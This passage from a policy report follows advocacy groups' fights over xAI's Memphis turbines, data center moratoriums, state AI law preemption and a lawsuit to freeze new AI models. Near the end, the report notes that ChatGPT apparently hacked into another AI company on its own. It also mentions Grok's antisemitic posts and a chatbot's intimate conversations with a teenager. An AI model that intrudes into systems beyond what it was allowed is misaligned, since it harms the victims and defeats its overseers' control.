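The EPA later confirmed that large gas turbines do need permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center then urged the board to change the county's policy to match, according to the NAACP. By then the dispute had spread to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines between August and December 2025, again without permits, at a plant that powers Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that the turbines were exempt because they were on trailers and would stay for less than a year.

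In March 2026 Mississippi issued a permit for 41 turbines at Southaven, according to the NAACP (2026). Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reported that the board unanimously approved the permit at a hearing nearly three hours' drive away, and that no community member spoke for the project. The NAACP and its allies appealed, arguing that state rules required xAI to offset its pollution by paying for cuts elsewhere, since the area fails the smog standard.

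In April the NAACP also sued xAI in federal court over the turbines it had installed before getting the permit. The NAACP counts at least 27 in its complaint, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, enough at full output to power about 400,000 average American homes. It says they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

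On October 19 the court refused the Justice Department's request to throw out the case. On October 30 Judge Debra M. Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown ruled that citizens may sue under the Clean Air Act and that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources." She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise but said the state's view did not bind the court. This is the opponents' most important legal victory so far, although Brown has not yet ordered controls or penalties. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which has not commented publicly on the ruling.

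Other residents have sued over the noise. In *Residents file lawsuit challenging noise pollution from Elon Musk's data center*, NPR's Eggers (2026) reported on people near the turbines who say the noise never stops. On September 23, the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a class action for residents of southern Memphis.

The city council took up the issue in August 2026, after news of a fourth data center surprised its members. *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026) describes an October meeting that led to protests, calls to the police and a fistfight at City Hall. Two weeks later, on October 20, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie. The council then voted 7–5 to halt approvals for 135 days, until about March 2027, while it reviews its zoning. According to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in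 favor of 135-day review*, Councilwoman Rhonda Logan said that zoning was the council's only power and that Musk could build in Memphis because the land was already zoned industrial.

Memphis Community Against Pollution organized residents and, with the coalition's help, made the dispute known outside Memphis. It did not bring the main legal challenges. It has not stopped xAI, and the permits for both power plants stand.

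### Friends of the Earth

Friends of the Earth had written about AI before most environmental groups did. In March 2024, it and several partners published a report arguing that AI threatened the climate by increasing energy use and by making false claims about climate change cheaper to produce and spread. The groups asked companies to disclose the energy use and emissions of their AI models over each model's whole life, and asked governments to penalize companies that failed to address the damage.

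The White House plan rejected both halves of the report's argument by proposing to remove references to climate change and misinformation from the federal government's main guidance on AI risks. By December 2025, Friends of the Earth had gone from calling for disclosure to joining more than 230 organizations in asking Congress for a national halt to new data centers.

### Electricity bills in Indiana and Georgia

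The Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer and environmental group, has spent decades arguing with utilities before state regulators. When Indiana Michigan Power proposed new terms for very large customers, the group helped negotiate a settlement with the utility, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which regulators approved in February 2025. New data centers above a certain size must sign contracts of at least 12 years and pay for at least 80 percent of the power capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. Other customers are therefore less likely to pay for an abandoned project. The settlement does not address pollution from the power plants, and the group has also called for a moratorium on data centers in Indiana.

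Georgia voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, who set rates for the state's largest utility, Georgia Power, and approve its new plants. Brionté McCorkle, who runs Georgia Conservation Voters, was one of four Black voters who sued to have the members elected by district instead of statewide. They eventually lost, but the case delayed the elections until 2025.

When voting resumed, Democrats won two seats from Republicans in a campaign about electricity bills. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that they won a third in November 2026 and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996. Data centers were only part of the reason, because Georgians were also paying for a nuclear plant that had gone far over budget. The old commission had already approved nearly 10,000 megawatts of new capacity for Georgia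 Power in December 2025, mostly to serve data centers.

### Amazon Employees for Climate Justice

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice organizes mainly among Amazon's office and technology staff. In 2019 more than 8,000 employees signed a letter asking Amazon for a climate plan. The group then organized a walkout, and the day before it, Amazon promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. The next year the company fired two of the group's leaders. Amazon settled their labor complaint in 2021 and paid them lost wages.

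In November 2025 the group published an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees, who accused Amazon of rushing to develop AI regardless of the harm to the climate. They wanted Amazon to run all its data centers on clean energy, though they did not ask it to stop building them. They also wanted it to give staff a say in how it uses AI, and not to supply AI for surveillance or mass deportation.

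Amazon stood by its 2040 target. It also says it buys as much renewable electricity each year as it uses. The employees object that yearly totals hide what happens locally. Amazon can count power from a distant wind farm against a data center whose local utility burns gas, but people near the gas plant still breathe its exhaust. The letter has not led Amazon to slow down. Amazon's influence over its power suppliers makes the employees' demand worthwhile, but they have no formal way to enforce it.

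### What towns gain

Trump promised that faster permits would bring the country "total industrial and technological supremacy". Supporters of data centers also point to tax revenue and construction work. In Memphis, a quarter of xAI's local taxes must go to communities within five miles of Colossus. That share came to $3.3 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The city plans to spend $1.4 million of it on home repairs and other housing help, and $500,000 on paying workers to clean up the neighborhood.

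Gerety acknowledged to Hendrix that local officials who welcome data centers are not "selling out the public". They need the revenue, Gerety said, and even a project with large tax breaks brings some money and construction jobs. The finished data center might employ only 20 people. Maia Woluchem of Data & Society, another group on the launch list, added that some towns in eastern Pennsylvania saw the alternative as a jail or an immigration detention center.

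Gerety replied that towns should bargain harder. They could require a company to pay for grid upgrades and new renewable energy before it builds, but most lack the leverage. The Indiana settlement shows that large companies will accept some conditions, at least when a state regulator is involved. Tax breaks further weaken the revenue argument. Ruddock cites an estimate from the research group Good Jobs First that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centers costs nearly $3.3 billion.

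The signers' reply on national competitiveness is weaker. Gerety argued that rules push companies toward better innovation, but gave no example. Conditions such as paying for grid upgrades would probably cost the industry little compared with what it spends on computers. The competitiveness objection is stronger against a national halt, which would directly limit how much computing power the United States could add.

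### A halt or conditions

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national data-center moratorium in December 2025 and introduced legislation for one in 2026. He wanted to stop construction until Congress had protected workers and the public from AI, higher bills and pollution. The legislation has not become law.

The launch-list groups differed on whether to halt data center construction. Friends of the Earth asked for a national halt, and the Citizens Action Coalition asked for one in Indiana. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice wanted clean power, and Gerety wanted terms that would make a data center "a better deal for the public". The AFT did not back a national halt either. Halting construction and setting conditions can work together, since a town that has paused construction can more easily demand conditions. They conflict when a company agrees to the conditions and residents still do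 not want the data center.

Local governments moved faster than Congress. *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the number of local moratoriums had "exploded" by August 2026. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77 percent of voters sided against data centers. In Ohio, all ten towns and cities that worked with Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that was not on the launch list, passed their measures.

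Citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so the votes took place mostly where opposition was already strong, and the results do not measure national opinion. They do show that the opposition reaches well beyond the coalition's usual allies. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters cared about electricity costs and local control, concerns that conservatives share.

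Memphis Community Against Pollution and other Black-led groups in the city made the fight against data centers famous, and Mahoney traces the national opposition largely to them. But residents of Northern Virginia were fighting data centers before xAI came to Memphis.

States will make the next decisions. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for pauses on data center construction. When one town turns a company away, the company can still build in the next town, and a statewide pause would prevent that. But a statewide pause would not have kept xAI from powering a Memphis data center from Mississippi.

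## Civil-rights, privacy and consumer groups

The civil-rights, privacy and consumer groups on the launch list had been working on automated decision systems for years before data centers became a national issue. A family turned down for an apartment, for example, may never learn that a computer program scored their application. These groups want companies to test such software, tell people when it is used on them, and be held liable in court for the harm it causes. Federal law requires little of this, so the groups turned to state legislatures. In 2025, Congress nearly suspended the state laws they had won.

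The day after the coalition launched, Demand Progress and its co-signers wrote to President Trump. They had heard that the White House plan would include preemption, meaning a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on AI. They wrote, "There is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium," and listed harms that states were trying to prevent, including chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors, biased decisions about medical care and deepfake pornography. Of the groups on the coalition's launch list, 38 signed this letter, the same 38 that had signed the May letter to Congress. EPIC and Public Citizen were among them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and TechTonic Justice were not, and they came to the People's AI Action Plan mainly out of concern about AI's harms rather than preemption.

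### A civil-rights law for software

The Lawyers' Committee has brought discrimination cases since 1963, when President Kennedy asked private lawyers to help enforce civil rights. In December 2023 it published a model bill on automated decision systems, the Online Civil Rights Act. The law already forbids landlords to reject tenants because of their race. But a rejected tenant who suspects the screening software of discrimination usually cannot see how it works, and the landlord may not know either.

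The model bill would apply to both the company that develops the software and the one that uses it. Neither could sell or use a system that discriminates in areas such as housing, jobs, credit or health care, even if nobody intended it to. An independent auditor would examine the system before its release and again once it was in use. Companies would have to fix the problems the audits found and explain in plain language what the system does. People harmed by a system could sue, and so could state and federal officials. Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, takes much the same approach, but Congress has not passed it.

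The most disputed part is liability for unintended discrimination. Suppose a tenant-screening program rejects Black applicants more often because it relies on credit scores, which are lower on average for Black Americans. Its developer could argue that the program only reflects existing differences. The Lawyers' Committee would ask whether the developer could predict missed rent just as well with less unequal results. Trump sided with the developers in April 2025, when he told federal agencies to stop enforcing, as far as the law allowed, rules against unintended discrimination. That made state laws more important to civil-rights groups three months before the coalition launched.

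### TechTonic Justice's estimate

Kevin De Liban founded TechTonic Justice after years as a legal-aid lawyer in Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgment, to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would receive. The state said the algorithm would be more consistent, but it cut many people's care sharply. One of De Liban's clients, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawsuits revealed errors in how the software handled some medical conditions. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using it because officials had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

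In his report *Inescapable AI* (2024), De Liban concluded that essentially all of the about 92 million low-income people in the United States have some basic part of their lives decided by AI. He defined low-income as having a household income below twice the federal poverty line. For each main area of life, including public benefits, health insurance, work, housing and schooling, he combined evidence that agencies or companies use AI with figures on how many low-income people depend on them.

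The 92 million figure counts people exposed to AI, some of whom may have been treated fairly, so it should not be read as the number of people AI has hurt. Nobody knows that number, partly because agencies and companies seldom tell people when they use such systems. De Liban also counts simple scoring formulas as AI, which is reasonable for his purpose because the Arkansas formula was crude by the standards of machine learning and still did serious damage.

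### What EPIC and Public Citizen wanted from the states

EPIC, a privacy group founded in 1994, published a scorecard for AI bills in 2024. Legislators, reporters and advocates can use it to grade a bill on what it requires, such as testing for harm, limits on the personal data a company may use and a way for people to enforce the law. This is useful because AI bills with similar titles can differ greatly. A bill may require an assessment but let the company keep the result secret, or forbid discrimination but let only an overworked attorney general bring a case. The scorecard gives higher grades for stronger protections, but it doesn't measure whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

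In July 2025 EPIC objected both to the White House plan's clause on state funding and to its instructions for the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. The plan told the commission to review its Biden-era cases and set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation", and EPIC feared that the commission would put business ahead of consumers. In December 2025 the commission canceled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The case is weak support for EPIC's fear, because two commissioners had already objected in 2024 that nobody had shown Rytr's customers posting fakes.

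Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, has drafted model state laws on deepfakes and lobbied for them across the country. By the summer of 2025, more than half of the states had laws on deepfakes in elections, many passed with votes from both parties. But in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of these laws in California, one of them on free-speech grounds.

Public Citizen's *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* is harsher and less careful than EPIC's reply. J.B. Branch said that states were "held hostage" and would lose federal money unless they stopped protecting residents. The funding clause was vaguer, though still a real threat. Public Citizen also blamed the plan for revoking President Biden's order on AI, but Trump had already revoked it in January. Branch made a better point when he said that the administration criticized "woke AI" while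 paying for Grok, a chatbot that had recently produced antisemitic posts.

Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, argued that regulation helps innovation by steering it toward social good. He listed "catastrophic risks" last among the things guardrails should prevent, though the coalition's mission text had left them out. Public Citizen sued over such risks sixteen months later.

### Monopolies, children and chatbots

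Open Markets Institute wanted to change who owns the industry. It contributed a roadmap to the coalition, written with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It recommended blocking mergers and exclusive partnerships between the largest technology companies and AI developers, and separating businesses that now belong to the same company. Cloud providers would have to offer computing power to all AI developers on fair terms, and customers could move their data to a rival. But AI developers need money, and without their deals with the largest companies, OpenAI and Anthropic might have ended up smaller but no more independent.

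Tech Justice Law Project came to the coalition through a lawsuit in which it represented Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

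In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Garcia's case helped bring about this change, which no regulator had ordered. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement meant there was no verdict on whether the chatbot had caused her son's death, and it left other judges free to disagree with Conway about speech.

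Mothers Against Media Addiction works on the same problem through legislation rather than the courts. Julie Scelfo, a former *New York Times* journalist, founded it to organize parents to support state laws on social media and phones in schools, and it has since taken up chatbots. Preemption would force a parents' group like this to start again in Congress, which has passed few laws on children's online safety.

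### Preemption after the White House plan

Republican leaders tried in November 2025 to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. More than 250 organizations signed a letter against it, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). That was over 100 more than in May. The letter reused much of the wording of earlier ones, and its signers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Mozilla and Friends of the Earth. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

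Trump then acted alone. Besides creating the Justice Department's task force for suing states, his order of December 11, 2025, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and threatened those states with the loss of some federal broadband money. Senators had objected to a similar link between broadband funding and AI laws in the summer. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. The order therefore also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass.

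The White House published that proposal on March 20, 2026, asking Congress to pass light federal rules and preempt state AI laws that placed undue burdens on the industry. States would keep their general laws, including laws against fraud and laws protecting children. This exception did little for the groups that had opposed the earlier bans, because many of the laws they had won were written specifically for AI.

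Congress worked on two versions with more regulation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the preemption would cover laws on AI development. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

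Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft, too, would override state AI laws, but it was harder to reject because no state could keep a model off the market nationwide.

By early December 2026 Congress had accepted none of these proposals, and the state laws remained in force unless a court had blocked them. Democrats, who want more regulation of AI, won control of the next Congress in November, so a ban on state laws is unlikely to pass on its own. A trade like the one Trahan, a Democrat, had already proposed is still possible.

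### One rule or fifty

The main argument for preemption, given in Trump's December order, is that complying with 50 sets of rules is hard, especially for startups. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California requires one safety test and New York another, the developer must run both or withdraw from one of the states. If one large state is much stricter than the rest, its legislators end up making policy for people in other states, who cannot vote them out.

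The signers of the July 2025 letter answered that companies gain when people have reason to trust AI, as carmakers did when governments made cars safer. They also pointed out that Congress had not passed comprehensive protections. A ban on state laws would therefore have replaced 50 sets of rules with almost none. They went too far in claiming that a company could then deliberately design a harmful algorithm and answer to nobody. Later in the same paragraph, they acknowledged that general laws on injury and discrimination would still apply, though regulators might struggle to get the information needed to enforce them.

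Rules on how a company trains and tests an advanced model probably do work better when they are national, as the industry argues. That argument is weaker for rules on how a landlord or an insurer uses software, because those businesses already follow separate housing and insurance laws in every state. The Obernolte–Trahan draft made roughly this distinction by covering laws on development. But development and use are hard to separate in practice. If a hiring program discriminates because of the data its developer trained it on, a state that can regulate only the employer cannot address the cause. The Lawyers' Committee's model bill therefore puts duties on developers.

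Most of the signers who have said what they want from Congress favor a federal minimum that states can exceed, which is also the position of the 2026 letter led by the Economic Policy Institute. Companies would still face the differing state laws they complain about. The signers accept this because they trust state legislatures more than they trust Congress to keep a law up to date.

### The permitting bill of December 2026

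Congress passed a large bill that matters to the AI industry, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, according to Groetzinger (2026), in *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*. Opponents were still protesting on November 30. The House passed the bill 249–176 the next day and sent it to Trump.

BAAJA concerns permits for energy and mining projects, and the dispute over it does not involve preemption of state AI laws. More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker run by opponents of the bill, warns that it would speed up pipelines, mines and data centers and make their permits harder to challenge in court. RuralOrganizing's *Tell Schumer and Jeffries*, a petition to the Democratic leaders, objects that the bill would weaken protection for historic sites to power data centers.

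The Center for Biological Diversity, a launch signatory, said the permitting bill weakened four major environmental laws in exchange for modest help with power lines. The bill's sponsors and clean-energy groups replied that it would get power projects built sooner and lower electricity bills, according to The Dispute Index's *BAAJA permitting bill* (2026). CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026) described labor unions and the clean-energy industry on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other. The coalition's members had agreed on state AI laws much more easily than they would have agreed on this bill.

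### Conservatives, AI-safety groups and a lawsuit

In 2026 several signers allied with groups well outside the original coalition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published that March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Five launch-list groups endorsed it: the AFT, Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project, the corporate-accountability group Ekō, and the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments to families and against monopolies. So did the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and two AI-safety groups, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI.

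These alliances soon took up specific policies. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right urged the White House to publish its voluntary security framework for AI (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Later that month, 20 organizations wrote to Senate leaders in a letter posted by the AI-safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Its signers included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, the Tech Oversight Project, and the lobbying arms of Demand Progress and the Economic Security Project.

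They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models. They also asked that states keep the right to go further, two days after news that the Senate draft would take it away. The AI-safety groups gained partners with long experience in Washington, and the consumer groups gained support for state laws from people mainly concerned about catastrophe. In return, Public Citizen and the others signed a statement that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks to humanity".

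*Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that an October letter from progressive groups warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to AI safety rules. Guardrails Action, the organization behind the letter, is not on the launch list.

Public Citizen made a much larger demand on November 12. With the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, it asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or releasing new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Public Citizen was the only plaintiff on the launch list. The plaintiffs want the freeze to last until there are safety guardrails and public accountability (Common Dreams, *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane'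 AI*, 2026).

The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems. Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Swenson noted that in July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT had hacked into another AI company on its own.

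California law lets a private group bring such a case only if it has lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the plaintiffs may meet this requirement. Persuading a judge to halt development at five of the world's largest AI companies will be far harder. Courts usually order a company to stop a particular harmful practice, but here a judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough to lift the freeze, which Congress has not settled. The suit also depends on a state law, which gives Public Citizen another reason to oppose a broad federal ban on state regulation of AI.
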